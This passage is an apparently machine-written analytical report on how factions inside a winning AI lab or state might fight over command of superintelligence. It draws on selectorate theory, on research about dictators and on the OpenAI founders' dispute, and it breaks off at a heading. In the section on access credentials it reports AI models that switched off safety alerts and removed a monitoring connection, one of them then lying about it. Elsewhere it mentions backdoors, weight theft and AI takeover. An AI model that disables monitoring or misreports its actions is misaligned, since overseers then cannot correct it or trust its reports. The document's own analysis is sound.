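# Conflict over who commands superintelligence inside a winning lab or state

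## What commanding a superintelligent system means and who could dispute it

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who study AI have long argued that whoever builds it first could gain a lead nobody could ever close, and could then hold power permanently. They usually treat the first developer as a single actor, but it will be a company or a state, made up of people who want different things. A company has executives, directors, founders, engineers and investors, while a state has political leaders, agencies and armed forces. They may all want their side to win and still disagree about which of them gives the AI its orders afterwards.

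The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2017), which describes how a system with a decisive lead could form a "singleton", a world order with "only one effective agency" at the highest level of decision-making. The agent in that passage is the machine itself, and it is natural enough to assume that a machine has a single will. *Superintelligent takeover*, an article in Dialogue Review, contrasts such a machine with human movements. A movement with 60% support may be able to disenfranchise the other 40%, but a faction within the 60% can still turn on the rest, whereas an AI is a "coherent single entity" with no partners to keep happy.

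If human beings are in command, they need some way to maintain that unity. Bostrom wrote in the same book that people in a position to seize power must also fear that "some smaller coalition of insiders" will overthrow them. He offered this as one reason why human groups hold back from taking over, but it is just as good a reason to doubt that a group that had taken over would stay together. A singleton does not need unanimity. A parliament can act as one agency while its members disagree, because they accept the way it settles disagreements. A winning group would need a similar way of deciding who commands, one that the losers would tolerate even when the prize is this large.

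What happens inside the group matters so much because nothing outside it would be left to correct its mistakes. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* lists the pressures on a badly run state today: other states may intervene, people emigrate, technology arrives from abroad, and happier societies inspire reformers. None of these pressures would act on a badly run singleton.

### The first project as a world government

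Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note published as work in progress, describes how the first successful project might come to govern the world without anyone planning it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. A project about to build AGI must decide what principles to train into it, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say wherever those principles are unclear or need changing. The board then controls this AI and the ones that follow. If AI speeds up AI research enough (an "intelligence explosion"), AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and sabotage rival AI programmes. Everyone else would regain power only if the project chose to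 hand it back.

For this to happen, the developers must get the AI to do what they want. Progress must be fast and sustained, without depending much on suppliers outside the project, and other actors must fail to step in early. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to succeed, since its own government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company does, and can take it over or threaten to. A project led by one government would not face that check, though other countries could still threaten war, or withhold parts needed for making chips, to get a copy of the AI. A consortium of governments would be harder to threaten.

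Most of this reasoning treats the project as a single actor. Forethought's discussion of companies is an exception. It says a chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or simply ignore them once AGI exists, and so become a de facto dictator. Forethought proposes sharing control among several democratic governments, so that if one turns authoritarian the others can oppose it. On this view, disagreement within the winning side is a protection, and a project that never split would be more worrying.

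In October 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described three possible paths for AI to his staff, as The Information first reported in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. One was an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would enforce safety standards on every advanced developer. Another was a merger of the main labs, or at least a common institution for their most advanced work. On the third, a single firm would use self-improving AI to gain so much economic strength that it could deprive all others of computing power, or "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Altman favoured the agency. He opposed the single-firm path, which he called obviously bad and said he included for completeness, as the journalist 龙玥 (Long Yue) reported in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*. He also said that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which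 path to push for, and that it must not fall behind in the meantime.

The problem of who commands arises for merged labs and international agencies as well as for single firms. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out that merging the labs would end the competition between them but move the struggle for power inside the new institution. OpenAI and Google, for example, might each refuse to be led by the other. An international agency would need somebody to direct its inspectors and decide when a lab has to stop. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned to the subject on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) notes that the proposal names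 nobody to check that labs comply. Control by "people" could also mean control by as few as five of them.

### The levers of command

A winning project is a lab or state programme whose AI is so far ahead that no outside rival can resist it. Command is the practical ability to decide what that AI does and to stop others from deciding it. A faction is a group inside the winning project that acts together and either wants command for itself or wants to deny it to others. (The word "superintelligence" needs some care in American documents. An executive order of September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of every kind, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, so an official paper on the subject may concern an ordinary chatbot.)

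Command rests on six levers, and different people usually hold them.

Model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the AI. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the system and retrain it to serve someone else. The company owns the weights and its executives decide who may use them, but technical staff handle the files, often on machines that belong to a cloud provider. A faction can copy the weights and leave the original in place, which it couldn't do with most seats of power. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that China could probably steal the training recipe for an advanced system, and maybe the weights too. An insider would have far fewer barriers to get past. A leak to outsiders might also end the winning project, because its lead depends on nobody else having the system.

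Computing hardware means the chips, the data centres and the electricity that powers them. Google runs its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from cloud companies. Some of these suppliers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have a financial interest in the lab as investors and can also cut off its computing capacity. A stolen copy of the weights is of little use without this hardware, and whoever runs the data centre can stop the AI without understanding anything about it.

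The instructions an AI is trained to follow are another means of controlling it. Labs write them in a document called a constitution or model specification and train the system to follow it. Executives approve the text, and fairly small teams of researchers write it and carry out the training. Directors could claim a say but do not normally draft it. The wording could settle a later dispute over command in advance. Dismissing the chief executive transfers command if the AI obeys whoever lawfully holds that office, but may achieve nothing if it obeys a named person. The AI could also have instructions that nobody approved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, counts backdoors and instructions inserted by insiders among the ways to take over an AI-controlled military.

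Access credentials are the passwords, keys and permissions that let someone run the AI, change it, or switch off the monitoring around it. Engineers and security staff hold most of them. A chief executive can order a change but would usually need an employee to make it, and the employee can refuse or delay. AI agents now do some of this work too. Huxiu, drawing on OpenAI's account, describes two incidents in October 2026. In one, a model switched off automatic safety alerts because it had read an instruction not to send messages too broadly. In the other, another model removed a monitoring connection and then gave a false answer about what it had done.

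Legal authority is the right to appoint, dismiss, forbid or seize. In a company, the directors can normally dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders normally elect the directors, though AI companies have some unusual arrangements. Legislatures, courts and agencies have authority over the company as a whole. A US order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess an advanced model before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Anthropic has proposed a stronger measure, a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department intervene in the training or use of a model that could cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure 50 people. Legal authority depends on other people's compliance, because a dismissal or court order has no effect on the AI until someone with access credentials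 acts on it.

The state holds physical force through its police, intelligence services and military, while companies have guards at most. It can seize a data centre and arrest the operators, but it cannot easily make them hand over keys or explain how the system works. Inside a state programme, control of force is divided between a leader who gives orders and the officers who carry them out. Whether AI could eventually replace those officers is a separate question.

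Nobody today holds all six levers. To use a superintelligent system, a faction needs several at once (weights, hardware, credentials and an AI trained to accept its instructions), but one lever may be enough to stop somebody else from using it. Blocking is therefore easier than taking over, at least at first. A would-be commander has to keep the support of those who hold the other levers. Selectorate theory, from political science, is an attempt to explain how leaders keep the backers they need.

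### The window before entrenchment

Entrenchment is the point after which nobody can remove those in command. The window is the time between winning and entrenchment, when insiders still can. Who can take part in the dispute depends on how long the window lasts. Five years would give staff time to organise, courts time to hear a case and voters time to replace a president. If it lasts five weeks, only people who already have some power to intervene, and already agree on how to use it, are likely to affect the outcome.

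Nobody knows how long this window would be, but AI is now improving fast compared with how quickly committees work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the testing organisation METR, found that the abilities AI needs for doing AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Lifland and colleagues see a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That reason is understandable, but the redactions mean that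 people outside the company, and perhaps many inside it, would find it hard to tell how much of the window was left.

Human politics does not speed up when AI does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical history in which a century of events fits into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. Forming a faction also takes time, because people have to find out who agrees with them without alerting those who don't. A commander advised by the AI could plan much faster.

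The need for physical work would also slow the commander down. The same paper predicts the quickest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress wherever research needs expensive or lengthy experiments. A project might therefore win through software while it still relied on human soldiers, technicians and officials for everything physical. That would keep the window open longer than the software figures suggest, though how much longer depends on how fast robots and automated weapons could follow. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), places the leading company's competitors only 3 to 9 months behind. A leader that spent those months fighting over command might lose its lead.

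The window also affects whether promises can be relied on. Forethought suggests that the first project should run under temporary rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years, as the countries behind the satellite organisation Intelsat once did. But if entrenchment came before the renegotiation date, those in command could refuse to renegotiate and nobody could force them to. This is a commitment problem, because others cannot rely on a promise that its maker will later gain by breaking. Factions that foresaw this would have reason to act early, while they still had leverage.

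All of this assumes that the AI would obey whoever holds command, which many researchers doubt. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, has said that AI systems themselves could take over within 6 to 12 months. An AI with its own aims could make the human dispute irrelevant, or exploit it by offering to help one faction against another.

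## What holds a ruling coalition together

A commander needs the cooperation of whoever holds the other levers. Political scientists have studied how government leaders keep such support, most closely in dictatorships, where a few people share great power and no court can enforce their promises to each other. A winning project would be in a similar position during the window. The comparison has limits, since every dictator so far has been vulnerable to foreign armies, popular revolt or old age.

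### Selectorate theory

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed selectorate theory to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity often lose office while corrupt ones endure. Their paper *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) sets out the mathematical model, and their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) presents the theory at length. They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office, because a leader who loses office can't achieve any other goals.

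The selectorate (of size S) is everyone who could be part of the group that keeps a leader in power. The winning coalition (of size W) is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is often about half of it. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party members or officers senior enough to install and remove leaders, and the winning coalition might be a few powerful people among them.

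Leaders can reward supporters with public goods, such as national security and the rule of law, which reach everyone, or with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to people the leader picks. The 2002 article gives the example of a leader who has $1,000 and could spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person. If the leader needs ten supporters, each could get $100 in private goods instead, and all of them would prefer that. With a hundred supporters, the private share falls to $10, and they would prefer the public good. A leader who needs few supporters therefore tends to reward them with private goods. In a winning project, these might be shares, a senior post or a say in what the AI does.

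Supporters put up with a leader who keeps most of the money because they cannot trust a challenger to keep them on. A challenger can promise them the whole treasury for switching sides, but once in office he learns who likes him and rebuilds his coalition from those people. Someone who helped him to power therefore has only a W/S chance of a lasting place, where W is the number of supporters a leader needs and S is the number of people he can choose them from. If a leader needs 10 people out of 1,000, that chance is 1%. The sitting leader has already chosen her supporters and has no reason to replace them, so she can pay them less than the challenger offers and still keep them. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call this the loyalty norm, and it gets stronger as W/S gets smaller.

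Oddly, this means a leader can pay patient supporters less. The challenger offers a single large payment now, while the leader offers a steady income later, and people who care more about later income will accept less today. Anything that shortens the time they expect to receive that income should raise the amount they demand now, so an approaching date of entrenchment could cause trouble.

The theory also predicts that leaders will want rules that keep the winning coalition (W) small and the selectorate (S), the pool from which it is drawn, large. Their ideal is an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections, where almost anyone could join the coalition, so its members are easy to replace. Coalition members want S small, because they receive larger rewards when there are fewer possible replacements. If W is very small, they lose by sharing with newcomers. Past a certain size,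 they gain from further growth because it weakens the loyalty norm and forces the leader to spend more on them.

All this applies when W is no more than about half of S. If a new leader needs a large majority, the sitting leader can survive by keeping just enough supporters to block a successor. If six people out of seven must back the successor, for example, the leader needs to keep only two. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think such systems are rare because members of the selectorate see the danger and resist them. A project that required a supermajority to replace its head, perhaps as a safeguard against rash decisions, would create the same danger.

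New autocrats are in more danger than established ones. In the 2002 model a leader learns at once who is loyal, but in practice this takes years, and until then nobody in the coalition can be sure of a place. Autocrats last about twice as long as democratic leaders on average, and those who get through the first few years often stay until old age or illness removes them. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2025) adds gradual learning to the theory and finds that leaders spend less on loyalty the longer they have ruled. A commander who took over with unfamiliar colleagues would be in most danger just after winning. Founders who had worked together for a decade would already know a good deal about each other, though not how each would behave with this much at stake.

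### A worked example with an end date

The 2002 model has no final period, so supporters can always expect more income. The simplified model below, which is this report's own illustration, adds a date of entrenchment.

A leader has resources R to spend in each period, pays x to each of W supporters, and keeps the rest. All payments are private goods. A challenger offers each of his own W supporters an equal share of everything, R/W, in the period when he takes over. In later periods he pays x to W people out of S, as the old leader did, so a defector has a W/S chance of being one of them. Supporters value a payment one period away at d times the same payment today. There are T periods left, counting the present one, after which whoever is in command needs no supporters and pays none.

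Let A = (1 − d^T)/(1 − d), which is what one unit of income in every remaining period is worth today. A loyal supporter expects xA. A defector expects R/W now and (W/S) × x × (A − 1) later. Loyalty is at least as good when

x ≥ (R/W) / (A(1 − W/S) + W/S).

Suppose any four of seven people can keep a leader in place, and d is 0.9. (Seven Anthropic founders jointly cast a majority of shareholder votes, but this example does not model their agreement.) With no final period in sight, A is 10, and the four supporters together need about 21% of R, leaving the leader 79%. The equation in the 2002 article gives the same figure if leaders pay only in private goods and supporters have no personal preference between the candidates. With three periods left, the leader keeps 42%. With one period left, the leader keeps nothing, because supporters have no later income to protect and will take the larger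 payment.

| Periods left | Leader keeps, if pay stays at one rate | Leader keeps, if supporters expect pay to rise |
|---|---|---|
| No end | 79% | 79% |
| 10 | 70% | 79% |
| 5 | 57% | 74% |
| 3 | 42% | 58% |
| 2 | 28% | 39% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The last column corrects a weakness in the formula. A rate of pay that is high enough with three periods left is too low with two, so the leader would have to keep raising it. Supporters who foresee those raises will accept less in the meantime. The pay needed to keep them loyal therefore stays low until fairly close to the end, then rises quickly. On these numbers, a coalition could look perfectly stable five periods before entrenchment, and four periods later its members could be ready to side with whoever offers them the most.

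The leader again faces the commitment problem. Permanent command is worth far more than R, and the leader would promise supporters a large part of it in exchange for loyalty now, but supporters have no reason to believe the promise. They have no more reason to believe the challenger's. Both rivals can therefore bid for support only with what they can hand over before the date, even though the permanent command they are competing for comes after it.

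Supporters could also stop anyone from becoming entrenched. In the example, a supporter's income is worth about 0.51R today if it never ends, even at the low pay that goes with a secure leader. The best possible offer in the last period is R/W, or 0.25R, so each supporter would do about twice as well if no one ever became entrenched. But they would have to act together, and any one of them might prefer to take command instead.

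### What could keep supporters loyal to the end

The example assumes that the date of entrenchment is common knowledge, which it probably would not be. If supporters instead see a 10% chance after each period that entrenchment has arrived, the leader keeps about 65% of R. If they see a one-in-three chance, the leader keeps 39%. In both cases supporters' pay stays level, and there is no last period in which everyone knows it's time to defect. The commander would probably know best how close the AI was to replacing the remaining human help, and would have good reason to keep that secret. But supporters who suspected this might defect early on a false alarm.

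Rewards that the leader cannot take back would also help. If supporters expected to keep receiving something after the leader was entrenched, they would have less reason to sell their loyalty just before then. Shares and bank balances don't serve this purpose very well, because they are worth something only while somebody enforces ownership, and an entrenched leader would decide whether anybody did. A veto trained into the AI, or a separate copy of the AI under the supporter's own control, would be more secure. But a leader who faced either one might still be removable, so the most reliable rewards could prevent the entrenchment that the leader wants.

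Finally, there may be no credible challenger. In the model, the challenger controls all of R from the first day. In a real project, he would have to recruit colleagues in secret and then get the AI to obey him. If supporters thought he could deliver only half of what he offered, the leader would need to pay them only half as much and would keep 50% of R even in the last period. If nobody else could run the project, supporters would have nobody else to back. They would also lose their bargaining power if AI could do their work, a possibility important enough to need separate treatment.

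No government has faced a date like this one, but a leader's approaching death is similar. In *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) used data on leaders' illnesses to test whether supporters desert a leader who will soon be unable to reward them. They found that the expectation of an early death greatly raised the likelihood of overthrow, especially where the coalition was small. This supports the central step of the worked example, that loyalty depends on expected future income. The parallel is incomplete because a dying dictator's successor will also need supporters, so coalition members can defect to someone with years of rewards to offer. Before entrenchment, every candidate for command would need supporters for only the same short time.

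### Sharing power without a referee

In selectorate theory, the winner of each round delivers what they offered for that round. The political scientist Milan Svolik doubts that dictators can be relied on to do even that. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), he separates a dictator's conflict with the people, which he calls the problem of control, from the dictator's conflict with his own allies, which he calls the problem of power-sharing. The second conflict is hard to settle because dictatorships have no independent authority that could enforce an agreement between a dictator and his allies, and because either side can resort to violence.

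The allies' only real protection is the threat to replace the dictator. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) models how well that threat works. A ruler controls a share λ of a country's power and needs a share κ to stay in office. If λ is larger than κ, he can rule alone. Otherwise he has to recruit allies who make up the difference. For example, a ruler who has 30% of the power and needs 60% must find allies with another 30%. He promises his allies part of the proceeds, but he may then withhold their share or understate the proceeds.

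Each ally has to decide whether to rebel without knowing what the others will do. A loyal ally receives b if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. A rebel receives whatever the challenger has promised, minus a punishment r if the rebellion fails. The rebellion succeeds only if more than a proportion p of the allies join. Communication has to be secret, so each ally has a slightly different idea of what the challenger is offering. An ally rebels when the offer looks better than p × (b + r). If p is 0.5, b is 1 and r is 3, the offer has to be worth more than 2. If r is only 0.2, any offer above 0.6 is enough. Severe punishment therefore protects a ruler even when most of his allies want him gone.

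Secrecy also causes trouble for rulers who keep their word, because allies who can't see the accounts may mistake a bad year for cheating and rebel. Boix and Svolik argue that this is why dictators set up politburos, councils and legislatures. Regular meetings with known rules let allies check what the ruler is doing, which prevents some mistaken rebellions. They also make a real power grab obvious, because the ruler has to break a rule openly. Svolik gives China's Politburo Standing Committee and the Chilean junta under Pinochet as examples. Magaloni, in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that parties and elections play a similar role by helping a dictator commit himself not to abuse his "loyal friends".

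Power-sharing institutions help only while the ruler's allies could still rebel. Boix and Svolik find that a ruler abandons these institutions when the balance of power moves far enough in his favor. They tested this on the survival of legislatures in dictatorships, using dependence on a few exports and the end of the Cold War as proxies for changes in the balance, and the results matched their predictions. This implies that a winning project's governing board could reassure everyone only while its members could enforce its decisions, though it might keep meeting for some time after they lost that ability.

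Svolik distinguishes two kinds of autocracy. In a contested autocracy, the dictator's allies can still threaten him, so he has to take some account of them. In an established autocracy, he has gathered so much power that they can't. A leader usually moves from the first to the second in small steps. Each power grab is too minor, or the outcome of a rebellion too uncertain, for the allies to risk everything, and each successful grab makes the next rebellion harder. Svolik expects few dictators to reach established autocracy, because allies often do react. Stalin reached it through the purges of the 1930s, and Mao reached it after 1958.

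Established autocracy is the closest historical parallel to entrenchment, but the two differ in how they can end. Svolik notes that a foreign occupier removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. A winning project would have little to fear from invasion or revolt, so its allies would be almost the only people who could act against it, and they would have to do so before the autocracy became established.

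The same reasoning applies to the timing of purges. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, points out that removing a strong rival makes a leader safer later but is risky at first, because it may provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. Koga predicts that dictators will purge when their rivals are temporarily less able to organise a coup. A commander might have such an opportunity just after winning, while the staff are celebrating or exhausted and nobody has yet worked out who would side with whom.

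Researchers disagree about whether a larger inner circle restrains a leader better. In selectorate theory, a leader who depends on a larger coalition must work harder to keep its support. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues that allies can balance a dictator only when he shares power with a few of them, because large groups have trouble coordinating and each member has a reason to let others take the risk of resisting. Both effects could be real. If four people control a project, its head can bribe them more easily than he could bribe four hundred, but they can also agree in private to remove him, which four hundred people could not do without him hearing about it.

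### How dictators fell

Svolik collected data on every authoritarian leader, except interim leaders, who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could clearly establish how 303 of the 316 lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
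| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik defines insiders as people from the dictator's inner circle, the government or the security forces. He counts every removal of a dictator by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. One example is Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The pattern holds when he leaves out leaders who had been in office for less than a year.

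The 68% is a share of irregular exits only, so it leaves out leaders who died naturally, lost a vote or handed over to an heir. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) report that about two thirds of all leadership changes in dictatorships over the same period broke official rules or established conventions, so removals by insiders come to a little under half of all changes. About a third of all changes involved open violence. The figures also do not measure a dictator's odds of falling in a given year, which depend on how many dictators stayed in power and for how long.

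The count of coups is also hard to apply to a winning project because a coup often replaces the leader and leaves the regime in place. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for another 27 years after Khrushchev's fall. If a faction removed the head of a winning project and took over the AI, insiders would have shown that they could still act, but everyone outside would be as powerless as before. A high rate of coups is therefore much stronger evidence that leaders struggle to keep command than that a ruling group will lose control of the country.

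Some ruling groups divide less easily than others. Sudduth and Bell, in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, found that leaders who used a strong and loyal coalition to overthrow an entire regime, as successful rebels do, were better protected than others against most kinds of forced removal. A lab whose staff had beaten every competitor together might resemble a victorious rebel movement more than a junta of generals. But rebels choose each other under danger and have usually tested each other's loyalty for years, while a lab hires for technical ability and many of its staff joined recently.

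*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, found that the likelihood of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts one. A coalition may therefore hold together because its members are content, or because they have all concluded that a coup would fail.

### How well selectorate theory has survived testing

The four authors' 2003 book tested their theory on a large scale, mainly by checking whether governments with larger winning coalitions (W) provided more public goods. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) found a serious statistical error in those tests. Countries with a large W are mostly democracies, so measuring the effect of W requires separating it from the effect of democracy in general. The book's analysis was meant to do this, but it controlled only for the part of the democracy score that W and S could not predict.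 It therefore attributed to W everything W had in common with democracy, exactly as if democracy had been left out.

Clarke and Stone reran the analysis with the full democracy score. A larger W went with higher government spending in the original results but lower spending in the corrected ones. Of 70 results for coalition size, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five had significantly reversed direction. The book had put the gain in life expectancy from the smallest coalition to the largest at nearly 13.5 years, more than four times too high.

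In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method but rejected the critics' conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy without the faulty step. The size of the winning coalition (W) had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of them. These results restore fairly strong support for the claim that leaders with few supporters reward them with private goods.

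A winning project would depend on the separate claim about loyalty, which rests on the ratio W/S, or how easily a leader can replace a supporter. The original data measured W on a scale of five values and S on a scale of three, and Clarke and Stone found a correlation of 0.99 between W and W/S. Nobody could tell from these data whether supporters were loyal because they were few or because they were replaceable. The study of leaders' health is better evidence on loyalty because it looks at whether supporters desert.

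Later researchers have tried to measure coalitions more directly. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) builds a measure of W from V-Dem, a large international database on political systems. The measure generally accounted for 30 kinds of government provision better than eight standard measures of regime type did, including among non-democracies alone. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* proposes using ethnic groups instead. S is the share of the population in groups that face no political discrimination, and W is the share in groups represented in power. This may describe some countries well, but it has no obvious equivalent in a research lab.

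*Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises work on the survival of whole regimes, not just their leaders, from 1789 to 2020. Regimes with larger and more diverse groups of supporters lasted longer. The predicted chance of breakdown in the following year was about 10% for a regime with one supporting social group and less than 4% for one with ten or more. This doesn't contradict selectorate theory, because a small coalition could keep a leader safe from its own members while leaving the regime exposed to everyone else.

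In Kiflemariam and Knutsen's study, a larger ruling coalition reduced the risk of popular uprisings but did not seem to reduce the risk of military coups or of self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes extra power. They also list a greater danger of coups among the drawbacks of a narrow coalition, but their estimates for coalition size do not support this. A winning project that already had nothing to fear from the public would therefore gain little stability just by including more people. Diversity might help more if it meant that different people controlled different sources of power, but the study measured social groups in whole countries and cannot settle that.

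Bausch's *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* reports a laboratory experiment with groups closer to the size of a boardroom. The groups competed, and their leaders then divided the prize. Leaders who needed only a few supporters rewarded only those people and kept their loyalty over time. Supporting a leader who needed a large coalition brought no such future advantage. The result fits the theory well, although the participants were playing for small prizes and had no power to arrest one another.

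### Where companies differ from states

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have applied their ideas to business as well as government. A summary of their book *The Dictator's Handbook* on the website Farnam Street describes the theory as covering "public or corporate" governance. A chief executive who needs the support of a few directors has something in common with a ruler who needs the support of a few generals. Several parts of the argument work differently inside a company, but some of them would again apply as they do to a government after the company had won the race to superintelligence.

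In Svolik's account, dictators cannot make binding agreements because no higher authority can enforce them. A company's founders can sign a contract and sue each other over it, so they can more easily trust each other's promises as long as the state is stronger than the company. If the company's AI became so powerful that no government could resist it, courts could no longer enforce a shareholder agreement, and the founders would lose its protection when they needed it most. In a state programme, the protection might disappear sooner, since the government could keep the dispute secret and out of court.

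Failed rebels also lose less in a company than in a dictatorship. They may lose their jobs and some unvested shares, but they will not be shot, and a skilled AI researcher can expect other offers. In Boix and Svolik's terms, r is low, so people will rebel for a smaller reward. Open revolt should therefore be more common in labs than in dictatorships, and a revolt in a lab is less reliable evidence of how the same people would act if the commander controlled an army.

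Staff can also resign and take their knowledge to a competitor. Selectorate theory doesn't account for this, because the supporters it describes choose between a leader and a challenger inside the same system. The threat to leave can be worth more to employees than any vote. It works because they have somewhere else to go and the company needs them in order to stay ahead. Neither condition would hold if a project had already won and its AI could do their jobs.

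The theory treats members of the selectorate as interchangeable, with equal weight, but people in a company hold different kinds of power. A chief executive might need four of the board's seven votes and, separately, the cooperation of one particular security team. The board could replace a director within a day, but perhaps not the only three people who understood how to retrain the model. W/S is a poor guide for such people, who could demand far more than the worked example allows.

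A board can also dismiss a leader without having a successor ready. In the 2002 model, by contrast, a leader falls only if she has lost her coalition and a challenger has assembled one. The paper speculates that without the second condition, leaders would recruit more supporters than they need, as insurance against a few defections. A chief executive who cultivates the staff and investors as well as the directors may be doing something similar. The people who removed such a leader might then have no coalition to support a replacement.

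Money may also matter less than the theory implies. Many people join AI labs because they have strong views about how AI should develop, and some of them would refuse any payment to help a commander they thought dangerous. The model can account for this through a term called affinity, which covers friendship and shared ideology but is kept small so that it doesn't outweigh the other terms. In a dispute over superintelligence, it could easily be the largest term. Shared beliefs might hold a founding team together long after the financial reasons had gone, or split it if members came to believe that the wrong one of them was about to take command.

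## Founders who split over control of OpenAI, 2017 to 2021

OpenAI's founders argued over who should command AGI years before anybody could build it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they did not want any one person or company to control advanced AI. Within two years they were negotiating over how much control Musk should have, and in 2018 he left. Around the end of 2020, a group also left and founded Anthropic. Both Musk and this group left rather than overthrow the leadership or give in to it.

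Most of the evidence about the first split comes from Musk's later lawsuit. OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' emails and text messages while defending itself against him. The company chose which messages to print and blacked out some passages, so the collection favours its side, but Musk wrote several of the most revealing messages.

### What Musk asked for

By mid-2017 the founders had realised they would need far more computing power than they had expected. Sutskever told Musk in July that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. The founders doubted donors would give that much, and agreed to create a for-profit company. On 11 August OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. That night Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

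Musk wanted most of the shares, the chief executive's post and initial control of the board. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded fairly firm about holding 50 to 60% of the equity. According to DW, Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had first asked for 90%. Musk was OpenAI's largest donor at the time and thought his stake should reflect that.

In mid-September Musk emailed a plan for the board. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would have three seats, and Musk, as the main investor, would fill four. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or, more likely, 16 people.

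| Directors on the board | Chosen by Musk | Musk's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% |

Musk said 25% was the least he would be comfortable with. He added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose", which suggests he wasn't planning a dictatorship.

Under Musk's plan, a new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two members of a seven-person board could block the appointment. One extra director would have ended Musk's majority, but that person could not have joined unless at least three of his four appointees agreed. Musk was promising to give up control, but this rule would have let him keep it. The same rule applied to removing directors, so the other directors could not have voted his appointees out either. The plan was only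 a sketch, and lawyers might have fixed this problem. Musk wrote that he was very tired and that the plan seemed roughly right.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman told the jury that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026) reported that Musk acknowledged in court that he had sought control, and said he had expected his share to fall below half "probably within a few years". Both men could be telling the truth, since someone can sincerely expect to hand over power and still refuse to be bound in case he changes his mind. But his partners then have only his current intentions to rely on, which is the commitment problem again. A contract could have solved much of that problem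 in 2017.

The founders also asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. Altman recalled that Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children.

### The "Honest Thoughts" email

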